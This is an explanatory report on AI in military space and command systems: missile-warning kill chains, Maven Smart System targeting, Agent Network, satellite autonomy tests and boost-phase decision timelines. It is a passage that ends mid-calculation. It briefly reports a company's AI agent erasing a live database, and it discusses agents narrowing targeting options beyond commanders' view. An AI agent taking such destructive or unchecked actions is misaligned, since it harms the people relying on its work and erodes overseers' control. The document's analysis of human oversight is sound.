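# Military AI in space systems and the speed of machine decisions in war

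## Military satellites, command systems and the kinds of AI they use

Military space systems are the satellites, ground stations and radio or laser links that armed forces use to watch for attacks, photograph territory, communicate with distant units and find their own position. Armed forces have been adding artificial intelligence (AI) to these systems, and to the missile defences and headquarters that depend on them, largely because commanders want to decide and act sooner than an opponent. Military writers describe fighting as a decision cycle in which a force observes the situation, judges it, chooses what to do, acts, and begins again. Software can run parts of that cycle at machine speed, sensing, deciding and acting faster than a person could review each step.

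### What the satellites do, and from where

Missile-warning satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust against the cooler Earth. Surveillance satellites photograph the ground or map it by radar. Communications satellites carry orders and data beyond the horizon, and navigation satellites, such as those of the US Global Positioning System (GPS), broadcast signals that receivers use to work out their position. An attack can depend on several of these at once. When US B-2 bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, they dropped GPS-guided bombs. The BBC's *'Sparring in space'* reports that officers of the US Space Force, the service that runs most American military satellites, said its units had countered jamming so that the bombs would hit precisely.

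Other crews watch the satellites themselves. They catalogue what is in orbit and look for craft that approach others or behave unusually, since a satellite with a jammer or a grappling arm can serve as a counterspace weapon, a means of disrupting or destroying other satellites or their links. This work is growing quickly. The BBC put the number of satellites at about 12,000 in mid-2025. By October 2026, SpaceX's Starlink network alone had more than 11,000, according to *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military after 5-day delay* (Wall, 2026).

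A satellite's height affects how much it can observe and how often operators can communicate with it. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, circles once a day in step with the Earth's rotation, so it appears motionless from the ground. Its sensors can watch the same large part of the globe continuously, and it stays in view of the same ground station. A satellite in low Earth orbit, at most about 2,000 kilometres up, moves quickly over the surface and can observe any one small area for only about ten minutes at a time. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, cites an estimate that four satellites in geostationary orbit give global coverage comparable to that of 72 in low orbit. Neither orbit suits every place, so the United States also keeps infrared sensors on elongated elliptical orbits to watch the far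 north, where submarines could launch missiles, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* explains.

Low orbit still has advantages. The satellites are smaller and cheaper, and they may be better at tracking hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre inside the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. An enemy also gains much less by destroying one satellite out of hundreds than one out of four. But communication is harder. A low satellite soon passes out of a ground station's view, so it must send its data down very fast or relay them by laser through neighbouring satellites. While a satellite is out of contact, nobody on the ground can approve or stop its actions.

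For half a century the United States relied chiefly on satellites in high orbit to warn of missile launches. The first Defense Support Program satellites were launched in 1970, and the Space Force has now retired the last two, as Albon (2026) reported on 1 October in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, is in service. The US defence department, which the US government has called the Department of War since September 2025, is adding a low-orbit network of at least 300 to 500 satellites, at a planned cost of nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029. Its first operational batch will have 126 relay satellites and 28 that track missiles. By 10 October 2026 SpaceX had launched 84 of the relays. ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites* also gives 84 as the total for the whole batch,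 which implies that none of the trackers had flown. Routine missile tracking from low orbit is therefore still mostly a plan. The article gives 2027 as the start of the batch's military service, but GAO doubts the timetable because the agency in charge has overrated the readiness of some of the technology.

### One missile, from launch to intercept

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. In missile defence, the target is a weapon in flight. Suppose a state fires a single long-range missile at the United States.

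The first link is automated detection, in which an infrared sensor in orbit registers the plume. Each satellite in the current system carries one sensor that scans wide areas and another that stares at a chosen region to detect fainter launches, according to *Sensors and Command and Control*, a chapter by the Washington research institute CSIS. On the planned low-orbit satellites, an onboard processor will turn the raw images into a two-dimensional track (position, motion across the field of view, and brightness) and send it down as a short standard message.

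People enter the chain at the second link, warning. At Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, a crew monitors the satellite data around the clock. During a drill that the BBC watched, one operator shouted "Launch Iran", the room repeated it back, and the crew then had to follow the missile from its launch site to its likely point of impact. A missile warning officer analyses the data and reports to commanders. How long this takes depends partly on practice. Ayre (2026) reports in *Seconds Matter*, a Space Force profile of one such officer, that in October 2024 her crew tracked nearly 200 Iranian missiles and cut processing time by more than 38 percent, drawing on lessons from a barrage that April. The figure comes from the Space Force itself, and the profile gives no baseline in seconds.

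The warning then goes to missile defence units, which use it to cue their own sensors, and to national leaders, who receive it through the Missile Warning Center and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury* describes the route to national leaders as it applies to a three-person radar crew in Greenland.

Once a missile's engines stop, its bright plume disappears and radars do most of the tracking. Because the Earth curves, no single radar on the ground can follow a long-range missile all the way, so one passes the track to the next. TWZ's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked* describes this sequence in an intercept test in December 2023. A forward radar acquired the target soon after launch. A command network carried the track to a fire-control centre in Colorado, which used it to point a second, sharper radar on a floating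 platform in the Pacific. That radar's job was to tell the warhead from decoys and debris, which missile defenders call discrimination. It has to be pointed at the target because its field of view is only 25 degrees wide. The low-orbit network would add another source of tracking data, since software on the ground can combine several satellites' views of one missile into a three-dimensional track.

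All of this feeds command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. The Missile Defense Agency's *Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications (C2BMC)* describes the network in the test as letting the president, the defence secretary and commanders watch a battle develop and manage sensors and weapons together. In 2015 the network's software already assessed threats and selected targets, although DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, noted that it could not yet coordinate engagement decisions across the whole system.

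People decide whether to fire. Two crews of five soldiers each, one in Colorado and one in Alaska, are always on duty, and either can take over from the other. Their commanders told Breaking Defense that some crew members monitor the sensor data and propose courses of action, while a director and deputy director judge the situation and speak to the authority who can release the weapon. The crew works within a "shot doctrine" from US Northern Command, so senior officers have made part of the decision before any missile is launched. Soldiers then launch the interceptor. Sheely (2021) calls them the "human-in-the-loop" in *100th Missile Defense Brigade assists with MDA flight test*, using the common term for a person who must approve an action before it happens.

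After that, the process is automated again. The fire-control software relays target updates to the interceptor in flight. The interceptor releases a kill vehicle, which finds the target with its own sensors, distinguishes it from the objects around it and steers into its path. The last step is assessment, when sensors check whether the warhead has been destroyed. This check matters because the kill vehicle has a mixed record in tests, and the operating concept is now to fire at least two interceptors at each missile.

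The 2023 test ended in a hit, but it is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a real attack. It began with a radar track, so it did not publicly test the satellite end of the chain, and the crews had spent months preparing for a single target. The crew director said in the U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test* that the system had never been used operationally. Warning crews have much more experience, from the Iranian barrages of 2024 and 2025, and commanders now want more from them than a signal to take cover. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome*, the head of Space Operations Command says that forces want "missile warning, tracking, and targeting". The article lists the speed of processing and confirming data as one of the biggest hurdles.

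### Automatic, autonomous and AI-driven

Much of this chain does not need AI, despite its speed. Many times a second, a guidance computer can measure where a target is, calculate where it will be and fire a thruster to close the gap, using only the equations of mechanics and a fast processor.

Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise*, distinguish three ideas that are often confused. Automation is a preset response to a trigger, in surroundings that change little. Early weather satellites broadcast their pictures this way. Autonomy is the ability to operate without constant human direction where events are less predictable. A robot, for example, may find its way around unfamiliar obstacles using a fixed algorithm that does not learn. AI can make a system more autonomous, but it can also be part of a system with no autonomy, such as a program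 that sorts satellite images for an analyst. Such a program is a decision-support system, software that ranks, predicts or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which gathers data from many sources for commanders, is largely a decision-support system.

Collision avoidance is the best example of autonomy without AI. Large constellations increasingly identify dangerous close approaches and move out of the way on their own, using classical deterministic algorithms, in which the same input always gives the same output. Frakes and colleagues attribute the use of these algorithms instead of AI mainly to a shortage of data. Thousands of close approaches take place, but there is almost no record of which ones would have ended in a crash, and a learning system needs that record.

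### From written rules to software agents

The US legal definition of AI covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. This definition is so broad that knowing a system counts as AI is of little help in predicting how it will behave, and knowing which technique it uses helps more.

The oldest technique here is the expert system, a set of if-then rules that engineers write based on what specialists know. A missile-warning satellite could filter its readings with a rule that opens a track if a source stays brighter than its background over several successive looks and moves as a rocket would.

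A trained classifier learns its rule from examples. Engineers give it many correctly labelled cases, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its own labels match. Researchers apply such methods to a satellite's "pattern of life", its usual rhythm of small orbital corrections, to sort satellites by behaviour and notice changes. Related methods need no labels and pick out whatever is unusual. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has worked on a tool named Agatha that searches constellations for a satellite that differs from the rest.

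In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score, and shifts toward whatever raises the score. This would suit telescope scheduling, where a few sensors must keep track of many thousands of objects. The program might get a point for every satellite it finds again before the track is lost. But if every object is worth the same, the scheduler may favor bright, easy ones and neglect a dim satellite that the commander is more concerned about.

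Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. A warning squadron could use one to turn a shift's logs and tracks into a written summary for a headquarters. The summary will read smoothly even if it is wrong, so someone has to check it against the logs.

A software agent connects a model, today usually a language model, to tools so that the model can take a series of steps toward a goal. If asked why a foreign satellite has moved, an agent could search the catalogue, book telescope time, calculate the orbit and send an alert. A mistake in the first step affects all the later ones, and the telescopes may have turned away from something else before a person reads the alert.

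In each case, learning adds some ability to handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule. A trained program can flag a satellite's manoeuvre as strange even if no engineer thought to list it. But its errors are harder to predict than those of a written rule. A rule that sets the brightness threshold too high will miss dim missiles, and anyone who reads it can work out which ones. A large neural network computes its answer from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, with no readable rule to check. Engineers therefore find its weak points mostly by testing, which covers only the cases they think to try.

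AI is hardest to test for a nuclear attack, where the stakes are highest, because the shortage of data that has kept it out of collision avoidance is even more severe there. Crews have recorded hundreds of regional launches in recent wars, enough to begin checking a program against real launches, but nobody has recorded a large intercontinental strike on the United States. A program for such a strike would have to learn from test flights and simulations, and its designers would have to guess how much a real one would differ.

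So a program's place in the chain matters as much as its speed. Faster radar computation leaves the crew director in Colorado with the same decisions to make, and may give the director more time to think. But a program that processes the alert, compares the options and presents one recommendation with seconds to spare could leave the director formally in charge with very little left to judge. The question is which decisions armed forces can make faster while a person can still understand and stop them.

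## Where AI is used in space operations and command

The harm a wrong answer does depends on what commanders let the software do with it. An analyst may have hours to notice that a program has mislabelled a satellite photograph, but a wrong command to a thruster takes effect at once. This section therefore covers the uses of AI in order of how close they come to action: analysing data, recommending what to do, steering the spacecraft and using force. It also separates fielded, tested and planned systems, which officials often mention together. Units use a fielded system in their ordinary work. A tested system has run in an exercise or in orbit, and a planned one exists only as a contract, a request to industry or a stated aim.

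### Analysing what satellites and radars collect

Armed forces want AI for analysis mainly because their sensors collect more data than people can examine. General Chance Saltzman, the chief of the US Space Force, said in late 2024 that the volume of data overwhelmed his analysts. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops*, another general warned that overloaded operators pick a favourite source and neglect the rest. Earlier that year, a third commander complained that the service was "not doing enough" with AI. The squadrons that track orbiting objects and predict collisions still did much of the work by hand, according to Federal News Network's *Space Force lags in AI, machine learning adoption* (2024).

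The Space Force now sorts its AI tools into three tiers, according to *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026). Enterprise tools are general-purpose programs that anyone in the Pentagon can use, such as GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial language models. Functional tools adapt these models to a profession, such as acquisition or testing, by adding its policies and regulations. Mission-specific tools are built for one operational job. One kind analyses launch activity to help crews keep track of what is in orbit, and another helps missile-warning operators identify the threats they are tracking. Space Systems Command, the service's buying arm, also wants the framework to help it draw on about $300 billion a year in private AI investment.

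These tiers reflect how closely a tool fits a job, not how much damage its mistakes could do. The launch-analysis and missile-warning tools are in the same tier, even though an analyst may have a day to study a puzzling launch while a warning crew must report within minutes. Edwards presents both as existing tools but doesn't name them or give an error rate, so it is unclear how much crews rely on them.

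Automated tools are not always faster or more accurate than the people they assist. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, an official profile of a junior operator, credits her with beating an automated task in a missile-warning system "100% of the time", which made reports faster and more accurate. The profile doesn't give the number of trials or describe the software as AI.

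In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, was seeking proposals for software to combine radar, satellite images, live video and intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the software should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. According to the request, existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart. The new software would attach a confidence score to each alert and could send the alert to an analyst, to a process with a human on the loop (the system acts unless a supervising person stops it) or to a fully automated process.

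Those seconds cover only the computing. A person still needs time to read and judge the alert. The score will help only if it is well calibrated, meaning that alerts marked 90 percent are right about nine times in ten. Engineers can check this for common events such as routine satellite manoeuvres, but they can barely check it for a large missile attack because they lack the data.

Older equipment limits all of these tools. At a conference in February 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said of the state of the networks that carry military data, "it sucks". Shannon Pallone, who buys command systems for the Space Force, added that the service has neither the storage nor the bandwidth to send all its data everywhere. Both remarks come from *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2026). Processing data in orbit might ease the shortage,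 since a satellite could then send a short result instead of a large image. *Space Force to Advance Data-Driven Space Operations With Stanford-Based AI Accelerator* (Jamison, 2026) describes a research programme in which the Space Force and Stanford University are studying this.

### Drafting a campaign plan

Some software goes further and proposes what to do. US Space Command, which directs American military operations in space, tested this at a four-day planning meeting attended by more than 70 leaders in November 2025. U.S. Space Command's *USSPACECOM hosts first AI-enabled summit* (2025) describes how each part of the command received five campaign objectives and chose doctrine, manuals and other documents to feed to the AI tools. One organizer called the process "AI generated, human curated": the tools drafted material for the plan, and staff members then verified it.

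The participants formed four teams, each examining the campaign from a different angle. One team, for example, assumed that Space Command was supporting other headquarters, while another assumed that they were supporting it. The teams switched tools on the second day to compare the results. The command then planned to put the best material into its 2026 campaign order.

This setting favours human control because planners have days to work, and anyone who doubts a paragraph can look up the doctrine behind it. But the command does not mention any team that worked without AI in its account, so the meeting does not establish that the tools improved the plan. The command does note which team generated the most options, but the number of options is a poor measure of quality. Staff who spend their time correcting a machine's draft may also think less about what it left out, and this risk is harder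 to notice.

Space Command's first AI strategy, from March 2025, covers electronic warfare and "integrated space fires" (the coordinated use of weapons and jammers in and through space) as well as drafting. Staff may have less than four days to make decisions in these two areas.

### From an image to a weapon in Maven Smart System

The best-documented system for recommending weapons is Maven Smart System, a software platform that the US company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that by March 2026 it was used by all US combatant commands, the headquarters that each run operations in one region or in one field such as transport. Most public knowledge of how it works comes from Pentagon and Palantir demonstrations, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* combines with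 interviews and company documents.

When a satellite photographs a missile launcher, Maven places the image on a shared map with drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports. The version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Before Maven, analysts had to consult separate systems, sometimes using paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the programme, estimated that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

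A computer-vision model then searches the image and draws a yellow box around the launcher. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that US forces must not strike, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An analyst is supposed to review the label. An analyst who accepts it can add the detection to a targeting workflow with a few clicks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this in March 2026 with the words "left click, right click, left click", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

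Next, a recommendation program looks for aircraft and other weapons that could reach the launcher. It ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike, and proposes munitions. The user compares the options, chooses one and orders the strike, then watches the result through the same sensor feeds. Stanley said people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems to do this.

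Large language models also let analysts question the system in ordinary language, ask it for possible courses of action, or have it look for patterns across thousands of detections. Until 2026 Maven's language model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. The company then refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic is challenging the label in court. In June 2026 CSIS could not tell which model would replace Claude. A new model would make different mistakes, so Maven's users would have to relearn which answers to distrust.

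A person has something different to check at each stage. The analyst can check the yellow box fairly easily by looking at the picture. A launcher that the model missed is much harder to notice because no box marks it. The weapon ranking may be correct about fuel and distance, but these do not determine whether the launcher is a decoy or whether the strike would be lawful. The map can show where civilians are, but someone has to take the time to consider them.

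### Claims for Maven's speed

Figures for Maven's speed are impressive but mostly measure output. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. An admiral who was then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for maps and satellite images, put Maven's capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. An anonymous NGA official said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

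None of these figures shows how many of the recommendations were right. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but it gives no accuracy figures. The exercise result is the best evidence of the group because it has a comparison, though it comes from a planned exercise rather than operations against a real enemy, which would hide. Maven plausibly saves a great deal of clerical work, but the public evidence that it also improves the choice of targets is weak.

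A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial" and that viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war in the Middle East. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). That fits the demonstrations, which leave the formal decision to a user.

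### How Maven grew, and what the March 2026 directive changed

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because its aircraft recorded more footage than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The mapping and targeting platform, Maven Smart System, dates from an exercise by the 18th Airborne Corps in late 2020, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System*.

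In 2022 the Pentagon divided the work between the NGA, which took charge of satellite and drone imagery, including the computer-vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. The contract grew from $480 million in May 2024 to a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion a year later.

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record is a formal acquisition programme with its own line in the Pentagon's spending plans. Maven's imagery work had already become one at the NGA in 2023, but Feinberg's order covers the wider platform. He moved oversight to the Chief Digital and AI Office, gave the Army responsibility for future contracts and promised rigorous testing and clear accountability.

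The larger change may be the role the Pentagon intends for Maven. Feinberg called AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a long-running effort to connect US sensors, weapons and commanders on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. He also asked for a plan that could place Maven permanently in an office for that effort. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official said this matters because a platform that shares information and suggests targets for people to review is quite different from one through which commanders direct their forces. The directive makes it easier to move from the first to the second, but doing so would still require further decisions about who may approve a strike and on what evidence.

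Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks making Maven permanent will push the armed services to provide proper training and maintenance. But she also thinks Maven grew quickly because it had little structure, and that permanent status could now impose more. In April 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the wider effort and had not set concrete goals for measuring its progress.

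Maven has continued to grow, from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran increased demand, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The same official named secure computing power as one of the department's biggest constraints. Officials have also extended Maven to logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and in November the Coast Guard included it in its plans (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The website of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office lists a Maven programme director, which suggests that the transfer of oversight has gone ahead. Public confirmation that Maven met the September deadline for its new budget status is harder to find.

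### Agents that look for targets continuously

With Maven, a user typically opens a map and works through what it shows. Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026, would have software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and bring options to commanders "within seconds". The named contractors are Palantir and the smaller Lumbra, and the partners are the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Agent Network's first uses include "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Pentagon describes the programme as launched but also promises testing throughout "development and fielding", so it is safest to treat it as still in development.

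The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The digital office's website describes the network's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The two descriptions are compatible if a person approves each attack. But an agent that reviews ten thousand reports and presents three options has already done much of the selecting, and the commander will probably never see what it left out. To check the agent's selection, someone would need to know what it discarded and why.

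Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes specialists who disagree about how capable such agents are. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word or word fragment it produces, and will make something up if a task needs more. This argument applies best to a model working alone, since agents are given tools largely so that they can pass difficult calculations to ordinary programs. Illia Pashkov, who runs a company in the field, has seen agents finish weeks of analysis in an afternoon, but he also points to a company whose agent erased a live database.

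A Pentagon intelligence security official with no direct role in the programme raised the more practical worry. Offices across the department are building their own agents, and the official thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. This concern applies whatever language models can do, because without a record of which agents are running and which data they can reach, nobody can trace a bad recommendation to the agent that produced it.

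### Software that flies the satellite

Satellite operators already leave much routine work to software, usually without AI. An official of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, said in late 2024 that automation had cut one crew from about 17 people to three for an entire constellation. The Space Force was then testing a program called R2C2 on experimental satellites. An operator uses it to compare several sequences of manoeuvres, picks one and sends it to the satellite as a complete plan, instead of commanding each turn separately.

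The Space Development Agency is buying the low-orbit tracking and relay network. Its director at the time named autonomous operation as a key feature of the fourth large batch of satellites, which the agency expected to begin launching in 2030. There is an obvious case for letting the satellites handle faults and routine movements alone, because hundreds of them will be out of ground contact for part of each orbit. They could do this with learned models or conventional rules, and the plan does not specify which.

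The strongest US demonstration of AI control came in 2026 and was narrow in scope. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent a neural network up to a CubeSat, a small standardized satellite, and let the network control the satellite's orientation. This is a function of the bus, which provides power, pointing and communications for the instruments on board. A satellite that faces the wrong way can lose power, lose contact with the ground or expose a sensitive camera to the Sun. *AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit* (2026) reports that the network steered the CubeSat to its objective within a single orbit, without human intervention, and avoided hazardous conditions.

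The laboratory trained the network by reinforcement learning. For a task like this, the network learns by controlling a simulated satellite, and its score might rise as the satellite turns towards the right direction and fall if it points in a forbidden one. The difficult part is moving the trained network to a real spacecraft, where sensors are noisy and the hardware never behaves exactly as simulated, so the laboratory ran extensive simulations and bench tests before the flight.

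The laboratory's announcement gives no pointing accuracy and no comparison with a conventional controller. One orbit at that height takes roughly an hour and a half, which is too short to show how the network would perform as parts age or radiation damage accumulates. The flight also carried two kinds of safety system. A "watchdog" detects when the AI is approaching a situation that engineers have not verified, so that a backup can take over, and a "guardrail" intervenes when the spacecraft nears a preset limit. Both ran in "shadow mode", recording what they would have done without taking control, so the test did not show that they could rescue the satellite from a bad command. People had set the network's objective, and it did not have to recognize an attack or choose a mission.

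*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) had already reported an earlier in-orbit test of a learned orientation controller, by a team at the University of Würzburg in Germany. That team also trained its controller in simulation, and compared it with a conventional one, which makes the result easier to interpret.

Whitney (2025), in a conference paper that the Air Force Research Laboratory cleared for release, argues that conventional autonomy reaches a point where each further improvement requires a great deal of manual work. A neural network might learn to handle combinations of conditions that would take engineers years to write into rules. But Whitney also describes a navigation system for a group of small satellites that operates autonomously using classical algorithms and no machine learning.

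Most of the AI known to have flown does something more modest. The main examples in Brown (2026), *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix*, are civil. The European satellite Φ-Sat-1, launched in 2020, used a neural network to discard cloudy pictures before they took up its limited radio time. Software on NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars picks rocks for a laser instrument to examine. Over its first four years, the software hit the kind of material scientists wanted more than 93 percent of the time, compared with about 24 percent when the team had to aim without seeing the terrain first. But scientists had specified in advance what the rover should look for, and a wasted laser shot does little harm.

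Military satellites may secretly carry more capable software, but the publicly known uses, such as discarding pictures of clouds, fall far short of what some officials want. Kelly Hammett, who headed the Space Force's rapid acquisition office, said in 2024 that "we can't have men in the loop" when satellites come under attack, because the response must be too fast and on too large a scale for people to manage. He wanted satellites to detect the threat and respond on their own. To do that, their software would have to distinguish an attack from a fault or a harmless close approach, which is unlike anything the rover or the CubeSat had to do.

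### Force, and decisions that resemble it

No public evidence shows an AI system aboard a satellite selecting a target and attacking it. At the February 2026 conference, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter and drone-aircraft programmes, called human control of lethal decisions "a red line for us", but he was speaking about aircraft, not spacecraft. U.S. Space Force's *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Air Force secretary announced American weapons in orbit. A weapon in orbit can still wait for a command from the ground, but the planned US missile shield, Golden Dome, would leave much less time to send one.

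Software may influence who wins a battle even when it doesn't control a weapon. *Decisions without deciders*, an opinion article in The Space Review, discusses the rules that divide satellite bandwidth, set the order in which users lose service and determine who receives which images. In a crisis, such a rule could cut off one unit's communications and preserve another's within milliseconds. Because people wrote the rule, perhaps months earlier, this is a form of advance authorization, which means permission for a machine to act when stated conditions are met. The article documents no case of such an automated rule going wrong in war. It warns that if a learned model made the allocation, officers might be unable to work out afterwards why a unit lost its link. It proposes that such systems record the data they had, the options they scored and the model version in use.

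### China, Russia and US allies

China's armed forces call warfare built around AI "intelligentized" warfare and treat it as the stage after "informatized" warfare, which depends on computer networks and shared data. In its 2019 white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, the Chinese government described intelligent warfare as approaching, but admitted that the armed forces had yet to finish mechanizing and urgently needed better information systems. Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities in his 2022 report to the Communist Party congress. These documents are good evidence of what China's leaders want, but they do not show what its units have fielded.

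Chinese civil projects offer firmer evidence of the technology. In May 2025 the company ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute backed by the provincial government, launched the first 12 satellites of a network that they hope will grow to about 2,800. The satellites carry AI models and exchange data by laser so that they can process images in orbit. This could be useful to a military because a satellite that recognizes a ship in its own images could send down the ship's position in a few bytes. The network is best regarded as tested, since there is no proof here that the Chinese military uses this capability and the first launch was a small fraction of the plan.

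China has also tried AI control of a satellite. In 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at Wuhan University had let an AI program run the small imaging satellite Qimingxing-1 for 24 hours without human orders. The program chose places on the ground and directed the satellite to photograph them. In that respect it went further than the network in the American test three years later, which only turned the spacecraft towards a goal that people had given it. But the Chinese experiment only involved photography, so it provides little evidence of whether China would let AI manoeuvre a military satellite near another country's.

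Much less is public about Russia. Its defence ministry set up a department for AI in 2022, but that does not show what software runs on Russian satellites or in Russian headquarters. There is too little evidence to tell whether Russia has little or is hiding a great deal.

US allies have mostly turned to American systems. NATO acquired its own version of Maven Smart System in March 2025 for the command that runs its operations, and planned to start using it within 30 days, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Siegel's *In the Seat* reports that four allied countries also observed an American experiment in which Space Force personnel worked beside air battle managers to try AI decision tools. Britain announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 to develop AI for military decisions and targeting. The partners had identified opportunities worth up to £750 million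 over five years, but these may not become working systems.

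## How many seconds a decision has

Decision time is the time left for human judgment after the other steps of an attack or defence are accounted for. It equals the time available before action becomes useless, minus the time needed for sensors to detect the target, software to track it, messages to travel and the weapon to arrive.

A strike on a ground target is the easiest example. Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher will drive away in 20 minutes. An image of it takes two minutes to reach an analyst, who needs three more to confirm what it shows and determine the launcher's position. A cruise missile 100 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres a second, needs nearly seven minutes to arrive. That leaves the commander about eight minutes to decide. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how faster software can give a person more time to think. If the analyst needs one minute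 instead of three, the commander gains two. If the target is a warehouse, which cannot drive away, the commander may have days to decide. A commander with 20 launchers on the screen has the same eight minutes for all of them, or about 25 seconds each.

The sum can also be zero or negative. Nobody then has time to decide after the event begins, so people must either authorize action in advance or give up the chance to act.

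### Hitting a missile while its engines burn

The boost phase is the first few minutes of a missile's flight, while its engines burn. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the development of interceptors kept in orbit that could destroy missiles during this phase. These space-based interceptors are the most disputed part of Golden Dome.

Existing American defences against intercontinental missiles are designed to intercept the warhead after the engines have stopped, while it coasts through space. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) says this coasting phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea, so crews have minutes to decide. But a light decoy in a vacuum follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and after decades of work engineers still have no dependable way to tell them apart. A missile in its boost phase, while its engines are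 still burning, is bright and usually hasn't released its decoys yet. Intercepting it then usually avoids the decoy problem but leaves much less time to decide.

*Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) calculates how much time there is to decide whether to intercept a missile while its engines are burning. A modern solid-fuel intercontinental missile burns for about three minutes. The interceptor must hit it at least five seconds before the burn ends, or within 175 seconds of launch, because after that the missile has almost all the speed it needs to reach its target. Early-warning satellites cannot reliably detect such a missile until about 30 seconds after launch, when it has climbed to about seven kilometres. Software then needs roughly 15 seconds of tracking to estimate where the missile is going and where an interceptor could meet it. The earliest sensible shot is therefore 45 seconds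 after launch, which leaves 130 seconds for both deliberation and the interceptor's flight.

The flight depends on how far away the nearest interceptor is. In one of Wright's examples, 2,000 satellites are spread evenly over 20 near-polar orbits, 300 kilometres up. To leave no gaps in coverage, each interceptor must be able to reach a missile about 500 kilometres to the side. It must also descend 100 kilometres, since the missile will be only about 200 kilometres high when its engines stop. The diagonal flight is therefore 510 kilometres.

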